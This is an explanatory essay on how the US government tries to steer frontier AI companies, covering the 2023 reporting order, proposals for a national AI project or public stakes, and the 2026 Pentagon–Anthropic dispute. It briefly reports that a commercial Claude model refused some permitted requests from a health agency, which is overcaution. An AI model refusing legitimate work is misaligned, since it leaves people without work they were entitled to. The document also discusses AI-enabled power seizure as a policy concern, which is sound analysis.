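# How Governments Can Direct Frontier AI They Do Not Own

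## Why governments need legal tools to direct commercial AI, and the 2023 reporting order

A few private companies, most of them American, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These frontier AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell mostly to businesses and consumers, and governments buy from them like other customers. The US government does not own these companies, but it has strong reasons to want a say in what they do. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use the systems, and its officials worry that they could help someone build a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid.

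Between 2023 and 2026, the US government tried to steer these companies by demanding reports, threatening to compel a contract, blacklisting a supplier, restricting exports and signing voluntary agreements to test models. Other proposals go much further, such as a state-led AI project or public ownership. The government's first measure, an executive order in October 2023, was one of the mildest. It required developers to report on their work to the Commerce Department. Even this required a legal power, because the government had little commercial leverage over the companies.

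### The state as a small customer

During the Cold War, the United States paid specialized laboratories and contractors to develop military technology, and some of the results were later put to civilian use. This is called spin-off, and *How to Succeed Without Really Flying* (Friedman and Samuels, 1992) gives jet engines as an example. In the reverse process, spin-on, the military adopts technology that companies developed for civilian markets. Japan's aircraft makers, for example, did most of their business outside aerospace and applied skills from their commercial investments to military aircraft.

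Around 1990, Richard Samuels and Jay Stowsky were among the scholars who brought the term "spin-on" into a debate about how Japan had caught up with the United States. Japan spent less than 100 billion yen a year on defense research, against more than 5 trillion in the United States, yet its manufacturers matched or beat American ones in many technologies with military uses. Stowsky, at the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, contributed a paper titled *From Spin-Off to Spin-On*.

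According to Friedman and Samuels, spin-on served the Japanese state well. But it makes it harder for a government to set terms, because a company with a large civilian market can do without the military's money.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract is small relative to its revenue. The contract, awarded in 2025, has a ceiling of $200 million. In December 2026, Fortune reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion. The ceiling is about 0.4% of that. This comparison is rough because the share was larger when the two sides signed, and the Pentagon may pay less than the ceiling.

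Traditional defense contractors depend much more on government contracts than OpenAI does. Friedman and Samuels cite a study of the 350 largest companies and corporate divisions in the US defense industry, which found that in the early 1990s the top contractors relied on military production for well over 80% of their output. A company that dependent cannot reject the Pentagon's terms without losing most of its business, whereas OpenAI could lose its whole contract with little effect on its finances. When the government cannot get what it wants from such a company as a customer, it has to try to require it by law.

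### The Defense Production Act

American presidents have turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could make private industry produce what the military needed. At first, "national defense" in the Act meant military and atomic energy work. Congress widened the term to include energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center brief (Mehra, 2025).

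Presidents also widened the Act's use. Gerald Ford used it to speed construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Donald Trump to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Joe Biden to relieve a shortage of baby formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the result as a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy. In October 2026, the Trump administration invoked the Act to raise fuel output, CBS News reported.

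Two parts of the Act matter most for AI. The first is Title I, whose section *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president put a defense order ahead of a company's other work and require any company capable of filling the order to accept it. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The section excludes employment contracts, so a president could use it to obtain a developer's services but not to conscript its researchers. Before controlling the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense.

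The government routinely uses its right to have its orders filled before other customers', according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). But its power to force new contracts and allocate goods is largely untested outside the Korean War and the pandemic.

Title VII contains various other authorities, including the relevant one here, the power to collect information. Section 705 (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) allows the president to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data. They must also keep the answers confidential if the company asks, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

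Anyone who willfully refuses a demand under section 705 risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The U.S. Code sets the same maximum penalties under Title I. The fine is trivial for a company that takes in billions, but the threat of prison matters to the people who run it. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 invoked the DPA and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023).

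Under the 2023 order, companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or had shown that they intended to, had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training and how they protected it from attack. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and how they protected those weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a system do harm, and describe what they had done to make the model safer. Separately, anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

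Until the government's standards institute wrote guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit flaws in software, could be used to influence events, or could copy or spread itself. During that period the duty covered only tests "the company has conducted", which left a gap because a developer that had run few tests had little to report.

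### What the thresholds counted

The drafters cared about dangerous capability. They defined a dual-use foundation model as a broad model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. But the order asked for reports on training that companies had only planned, and nobody can check a model against that definition before it exists. So the drafters based the reporting rule on how much computation a company planned to use, because the company knows that in advance.

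Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty to report applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The duty also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, if the machines were in a single data center and connected by a fast network.

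Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips, each completing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of a rated peak of 10^15, which is realistic for the period. Together the chips complete 1.2×10^19 operations a second. A 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds) comes to 9.3×10^25 operations, just below the line, so the company doesn't have to report the model. It would have to report a 100-day run, which comes to 1.04×10^26. The run would cross the line on day 97, though the model need not change much that day. If the same chips were training a model on biological sequences, they would cross the lower line in under two and a half hours.

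The cluster rule measured rated peak speed instead of work done. At 10^15 operations a second each, these 30,000 chips have a combined peak of 3×10^19 operations a second, less than a third of the cluster threshold. The company could therefore have to report its model but not its cluster.

Counting the operations used in training has two advantages. The count is hard to fake on a large scale, because it depends on how many chips a company has and how long they run, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But the count is only an indirect measure of danger. A developer with better methods or data can reach the same ability with fewer operations. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers can pick up some of its skills with little computation, and a group that trains published weights a little further may do hardly any computation of its own. The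 count also leaves out the computation a model uses after training, when it works at length on a hard question. Conversely, a huge, inefficient training run can exceed the reporting threshold and produce nothing dangerous.

The order partly allowed for this by telling the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Any fixed number would have needed it.

### The proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys of defense industries, was responsible for turning section 4.2 into a standing system. It began with a mandatory one-off survey of known developers on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

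Under the proposal, a company would e-mail BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. BIS would then send questions, which had to cover the topics in the order but could also cover others. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

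The proposal also tightened the definitions. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would report half the total, and the 100-day run above would come to 5.2×10^25 operations, far below the threshold. For clusters, BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center.

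BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large. Zero was a serious possibility because the rule was meant for the next generation of models, and its training threshold was higher than the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 had to report, which is a small burden for companies of that size.

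### The legal objection

Republicans in Congress and libertarian groups attacked the reporting duty as an abuse of a wartime law. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member from South Carolina called it executive overreach and illegal, and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. The member also argued that the DPA grants extraordinary powers for wars and emergencies, but AI is not going away, so the new powers would have no natural end.

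Mehra turns the complaint into a legal argument. Section 705 lets the president collect information for "the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA, and the DPA exists to secure supplies of goods and services for national defense. AI was not in short supply. On this reading, the government wanted the information to prepare future regulation, which is a different purpose. Mehra adds that courts have grown wary of presidents and agencies that claim vast powers under old statutes, and argues that a lawful order would need a concrete link to defense capabilities and a specific threat.

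Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, replies by pointing to the wording of the statute. Section 705 covers "any person" and lets the president decide what is necessary. Congress amended it in 2003 to confirm that it extends to studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS carried out a survey on artificial intelligence under the section in 1994. Past surveys were mostly one-off, but nothing in the text rules out a continuing one. Bullock also quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who says section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker's paper *A DPA for the 21st Century* examined the Act as a tool for governing AI.

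Bullock's argument seems stronger than Mehra's, at least for most of what the order demanded. Mehra relies on aims such as fighting discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, which do not appear in the reporting duties of section 4.2. Those duties concern weapons, cyberattacks and the security of models. BIS also had a plausible defense purpose. Military suppliers were going to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who could make the models, how reliable they were and how well their makers protected them. The link to defense is weaker for questions such as whether a model can copy itself, where BIS had to argue that the defense industry must prepare for an enemy's use of the same technology. Even if the survey is legal, critics can still object that a continuing survey of a civilian industry is a poor use of an emergency law, and Bullock concedes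 that they can reasonably call it bad policy.

According to Bullock, none of the leading developers, which were the companies best placed to sue, objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer. OpenAI asked BIS to limit what it collected and how it used the answers.

### What the order gave the government

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in a summary based on a copy from November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation came before any court could settle the matter. It removed the instruction to collect reports but left the underlying power, Section 705, in place.

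The order gave the government information it could not otherwise require. Developers had already promised to share some safety findings, but they chose what to share and when, whereas the order let officials choose the questions and backed them with a criminal penalty. Bullock also expected BIS staff to learn over the years which questions were worth asking, but the order lasted less than fifteen months and produced only one survey and an unfinished rule, which left little time for that. The order also did little for public oversight of the companies or the state, because the confidentiality rule that protected trade secrets also kept outsiders from seeing what officials had learned and what they did about it.

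The order gave the government no power to stop or change a model. If a company's own tests showed that its system could help a novice make a pathogen, section 4.2 required the company to report the result and describe any safeguards it had added. The Commerce Department could not use that section to delay training, demand safeguards or block the model's release. It also had no right to run its own tests before release, though companies later agreed to such testing voluntarily. To impose any of these requirements, the government would have needed a new law or the much stronger powers of Title I, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026.

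## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI or public ownership of AI companies

The 2023 order let officials ask questions about frontier AI, but the companies still decided what to build and when to release it. Some writers and politicians want the state to make those decisions, or at least share in them. The most ambitious idea is a national AI project, which its supporters often call a Manhattan Project for AI, after the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. In 2026, politicians from both ends of the political spectrum also began to discuss public ownership of shares in AI companies. The state could run a national project or own shares in the companies without doing both.

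### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024. *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at all intellectual work. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but also argues that the government would be right to step in.

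Aschenbrenner expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by about 2025 or 2026, and to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. A frightening event might speed this up, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs. Officials would then ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

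Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and then very fast, as it did with COVID-19 and the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the president about the bomb in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for research. The full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941.

Much of the argument for a project rests on the risk that a rival could steal a model by copying its weights. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company could keep its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service, because that would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centers. The chapter treats a lead of even a few months over China as potentially decisive in a war, and theft would wipe out that lead.

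Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive or nonprofit board should not control superintelligence, because it would be a military weapon and democracies put such weapons under elected governments. He adds that the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

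The remaining reason is safety. A developer that sees ambiguous test results might need to delay its next training run by three months, but would be tempted to carry on if competitors were close behind. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation is too slow for such decisions, but admits that a government project might not handle them competently either.

Dubach describes the plan in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* as the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner expects a less direct arrangement, in which the labs, the cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture and the labs would agree to merge more or less voluntarily. Their relationship with the Pentagon would resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and they could sell civilian products once the dangerous period had passed. Shareholders might therefore keep their shares, but the state would control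 the most important work.

As of December 2026, the period Aschenbrenner named for the start of the project has only just begun. The technical part of his forecast has held up well. AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics and writes most of the code at the leading labs. The political part has not come true so far. The government has become much more involved, through military contracts, a blacklisting, export controls and pre-release testing, but the companies remain separate and private. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they were creating a national structure to govern themselves. These developments are only weak evidence against the forecast, because Aschenbrenner expected the state to move late and suddenly. He will have been wrong if 2028 ends without a project.

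### The proposal reaches Washington

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects American security.

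The Commission's recommendation is less radical than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The Commission wanted Congress to authorize and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority an order can have under Title I of the DPA. The recommendation does not mention a merger, a secret laboratory or state ownership. It would make the government a very large customer, with far more bargaining power than its small contracts have given it.

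The report offers little evidence that the country needs to race. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, finds that the United States leads in AI models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, has an advantage in advanced chips. The chapter documents China's wish to lead the world in AI and its work on military uses, but neither amounts to a program to build AGI. The report runs to almost 800 pages but mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends racing to build it. The Commission's members received classified briefings and may have known more than they published, but Congress could not expect the public to accept a project of this size on unpublished evidence.

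The Commission also left the goal unclear. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and in the same sentence as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A program could meet the first definition years before the second. The chapter also lists the inefficiency of state-directed innovation among China's handicaps, which is in tension with the report's recommendation of a state-directed program.

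A year later, President Trump used the comparison for a different kind of program. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order of November 24, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. Researchers are to use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order gives the Energy Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

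The order directs government agencies and invites companies to join through research agreements, with rules on who owns the resulting inventions. It does not require an AI developer to share its weights, merge with a competitor or delay a model. It depends on money Congress has appropriated, whereas the Commission wanted new funds. The Genesis Mission is a program for using AI in science, and it gives the government almost no say over how companies build the most capable general-purpose models.

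### Whether one project would be safer

The best reason to think a single project would be safer is that it would face less competition. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If its tests produce a worrying result, it can pause for about two months before another American company overtakes it. A project that had absorbed all the American companies could pause for eight months. It could also pool their safety researchers, and it would have only one set of weights to guard. A single order could stop it, whereas separate companies would have to agree to stop together.

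But the eight months hold only if China does not speed up in response. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that motivate a race also make it dangerous. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to prevent that, by war if necessary. A government in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of what it builds. In their view, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both would prefer that neither raced, but each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do so. An American program with the declared aim of winning would make that trust much harder to build.

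Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to respond to a Manhattan Project for AI with sabotage. A state that saw another country approaching dominance in AI could hack its training runs or, in the extreme, attack its data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Private data centers are exposed to the same attacks, and a state that misjudged its rival's progress might strike too late or not at all. But a national project would give rivals one obvious target and leave no doubt about the project's purpose.

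The risk of theft is a good argument for government help with security, but a weaker one for merging the companies into a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a 12-month investigation, concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. But the original Manhattan Project also failed to keep its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The government could also help the companies vet staff and defend their networks without merging them.

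Central control would also leave fewer people able to catch mistakes. Today the leading companies publish safety results, outside evaluators test their models, and a worried employee can join a competitor or speak to a journalist. Secrecy rules would end much of this. Aschenbrenner notes that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. Confirmation would give senators a say in who runs the project, but they would still need access to its work to judge whether it was safe.

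The most difficult objection is that a government project could give a president too much power. Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the government without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the state more because American institutions have checked its power for more than two centuries, and he gives the example of generals who refuse illegal orders. But if AI can replace a lab's employees, it can also replace soldiers and officials, and a president who commanded the only superintelligence would depend much less on people who could refuse. Having several competing companies at least makes it harder for any one person to gain that much power.

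Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reached a similar view in its essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It was uncertain how centralizing would affect racing and security, and tentatively opposed it because it would concentrate power. That seems right on the present evidence, since the benefits depend on guesses about how China would react, while a merger would directly eliminate independent centers of power.

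A government might create a centralized AI project in a crisis despite the objections. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from that scenario and identifies four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US control. Such work is useful even to opponents of centralization, because officials would have little time to design safeguards in an emergency.

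### Options short of a single national project

One alternative is to share control with allies. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. An AI version could include Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and Japan and South Korea, which supply parts of the chip industry. Allied governments with access to the project could object if an American president misused it. But the original agreement was secret, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear research. To last longer, an allied AI partnership would need a public treaty and probably some control over chips or computing sites in each country.

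The state could also gain control in small steps, which researchers at Convergence Analysis, a think tank, called "soft nationalization" in 2024. A government might begin with reporting duties, then add security rules, vetting of researchers, limits on foreign access, and a requirement that officials approve each major release. The companies would keep their shareholders, but officials would make more and more of the important decisions. Unlike a sudden takeover, this approach would let courts examine each measure and a later government drop the ones that fail. But Congress might never vote on the whole arrangement, and the public could find it hard to tell who was responsible for a dangerous release.

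### The ownership proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which his Senate office announced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on these companies' stock, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business, so that the public received half of the AI business.

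Sanders's office values the resulting fund at $7 trillion and proposes to start with an annual payment of 5%, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. The sum depends on current share prices, and a company that loses money, as OpenAI does, has no profit to distribute. The fund might have to sell shares to make its payments, and it would lose votes with every sale. If share prices fell, the fund and its payments would shrink, even though the public would have paid nothing for its shares and the office says the companies would bear the losses.

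President Trump has embraced a looser version of the idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters on June 5 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His administration had already taken a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and considered a takeover of Spirit Airlines (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, Associated Press). But the remarks surprised some of the AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner, and a former White House aide called them an "opening move".

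OpenAI, by contrast, had been promoting public stakes. That same week Altman, its chief executive, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies, but refused to support 50%. By early July, he had reportedly proposed 5%. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.5 billion, or roughly $125 per American. OpenAI wanted other labs to hand over similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The government might put the shares into the "Trump accounts" it created for children's savings, or into a public wealth fund. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part.

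### How much control a stake would bring

A shareholder with 5% of a company receives 5% of any dividends and benefits if the share price rises. With one vote per share, it also has 5% of the votes, far too few to pass or block an ordinary resolution. Even a large holding may not bring control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has had the right to appoint OpenAI's board since the company reorganized in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Shareholders also seldom vote on whether to train or release a particular model. Managers make those decisions under the board's supervision.

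The Intel stake shows how passive public ownership can be. Under the terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government got no board seat and no special right to information, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. With a similar stake in OpenAI, officials would learn less about its models than they did under the 2023 reporting order.

The Sanders bill is designed to give the public real influence through a seven-member commission that would vote the shares. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, notes that the commission would also name representatives to each company's board. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any measure that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.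 Since it would hold half of every leading company, it could also press all of them to slow down at the same time. That would ease the race between them without a merger, but it would give seven people a great deal of power.

A golden share is a cheaper way to get a veto. Its owner can block decisions listed in the company's rules, however small the holding. The Trump administration obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it lets the government veto plant closures and some other business decisions. It was unclear in July whether officials would seek the same from AI companies. For an AI developer, the list could include releasing a model above a certain level of capability or transferring weights abroad. The government could then stop a model, which it could not do under the 2023 order. But officials would also need a right to see test results, or they would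 not know when to use the veto. Without published criteria, they could use it to punish a company for political reasons.

Ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest. If it holds $42.5 billion in OpenAI shares, delaying a dangerous model could cost the public fund money, a concern that a regulator without shares would not have. At the time of OpenAI's offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models, Axios reported.

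### Opposition and the state of the talks

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Trump's supporters of hypocrisy for welcoming state ownership of AI companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

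Adam Thierer argues more broadly in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage or own the new technology in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting such a call, but it does not show that all of them were mistaken. The United States kept nuclear weapons under state control, for example, and few people regret it. Thierer's argument is more convincing against ownership as a way to share wealth, because taxes on profits could do the same without making the government a part-owner of the companies it regulates.

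In June, Stan reported that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in the AI companies. A company could donate shares, but the 50% levy would need an act of Congress. The companies would probably argue in court that the levy takes their property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

The talks do not appear to have produced a stake by December 2026. In November, Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) was still comparing ways for the government to own parts of AI companies by whether they spread the gains and whether they strengthen public oversight. Roll Call judged in June that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump has spoken of letting Americans benefit from the success of AI, which is a much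 smaller commitment than giving a public commission half the votes.

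## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026, the Pentagon tried to influence Anthropic through threats rather than the votes that come with owning shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the military use them for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might force the company to supply Claude under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), or bar it from defense work as a security risk. He never issued a Title I order, but he did bar the company. Federal courts in California and Washington have since reached opposite results under two different laws.

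### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with a model, let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack without human control, and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the military used Claude.

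That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He gave them 180 days, according to Rozenshtein.

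Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he objected that the law had not been written with AI in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that threatens security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the company's restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

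The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. The same day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, but OpenAI did not insist on the limits Anthropic had wanted. The deal reportedly included a technical "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, a system that helps the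 military choose targets.

### What Title I could compel

Hegseth's threat to use Title I was legally the most far-reaching, because carrying it out would have made a company serve the military on terms it had rejected. Whether the law allows this depends on what the government demands. It could ask for priority access to Claude as Anthropic already sells it, for the same model without the usage policy, or for a model that Anthropic has retrained to remove its safeguards.

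Priority access, which would put the Pentagon's requests ahead of other customers', would be easy to justify legally. The government already buys software and IT services this way. A federal rule lets companies reject orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", but Anthropic already supplied this service. The company would also struggle to invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises vast power, because Title I grants this power explicitly. The First Amendment's protection of speech would hardly apply, since faster service would not make Anthropic express anything. But priority access would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the usage policy would still have applied.

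The demand for Claude without the policy is much harder to judge. The government could argue that only the terms of sale change, since the model's weights and abilities stay the same. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. The rule on rejecting orders also lets a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". However, the Commerce Department can override both grounds for refusal.

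The major questions doctrine helps Anthropic somewhat. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and Congress never clearly said that a president could rewrite an AI company's usage policy. But Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct private industry, so a broad reading is less surprising than it would be for most statutes. A free-speech claim looks weaker, because the policy governs what customers do, and rewriting it would not change the model's answers. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation power arguably favors the government, though he quotes Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk".

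If the government demanded a retrained model, Anthropic would have the better case, because a model with different behavior looks like a new product. Some agencies believe the DPA can make companies accept orders for things they do not normally produce, but James Baker, the former military appeals judge, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. The government's best reply is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

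Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The Pentagon would have a stronger statute than the FBI, which relied on the All Writs Act, a law that fills gaps in court procedure. Retraining would also raise a serious First Amendment question. If a developer's training choices express its values, the order would force it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

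In practice, the second demand could lead to the third. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If a model's training makes it refuse a military task, deleting the usage policy will not make it comply. The Pentagon would then have to ask for retraining, the demand for which its legal position is weakest.

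### The threat and the Act's expiry

Hegseth could put pressure on Anthropic without being sure of winning in court. A company that defies a Title I order risks criminal penalties, so Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. Even a company with good arguments might prefer to negotiate, and Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be enough leverage. The government also has a reason not to use the power, because a court could narrow an order once it was issued.

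Anthropic did not give in to the threat, partly because the ultimatum was contradictory. A Title I order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while the designation treated it as a danger. According to Rozenshtein, other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. Their acceptance is little evidence of whether threats work, since those developers may never have objected to the terms.

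In September 2026, Trump said that the Defense Production Act and other existing laws already gave the government the power to deal with AI threats, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. It is doubtful that these laws let the government stop a dangerous model, the emergency people worry about most. Title I of the act is meant to make companies produce and deliver goods and services. A president might try to halt a training run by allocating the developer's computers to other work, but no court has ruled on such an order.

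The Act was also close to expiring. In February, Rozenshtein gave its expiry date as September 2026, and by September Phillips gave it as December. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have renewed it beyond that month. The administration was still issuing rules under it. Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026), published on December 3, describes new Interior Department rules for priority energy orders. If the Act lapses, the president will lose the main powers of Title I and the power to demand information, which supported the 2023 reporting order.

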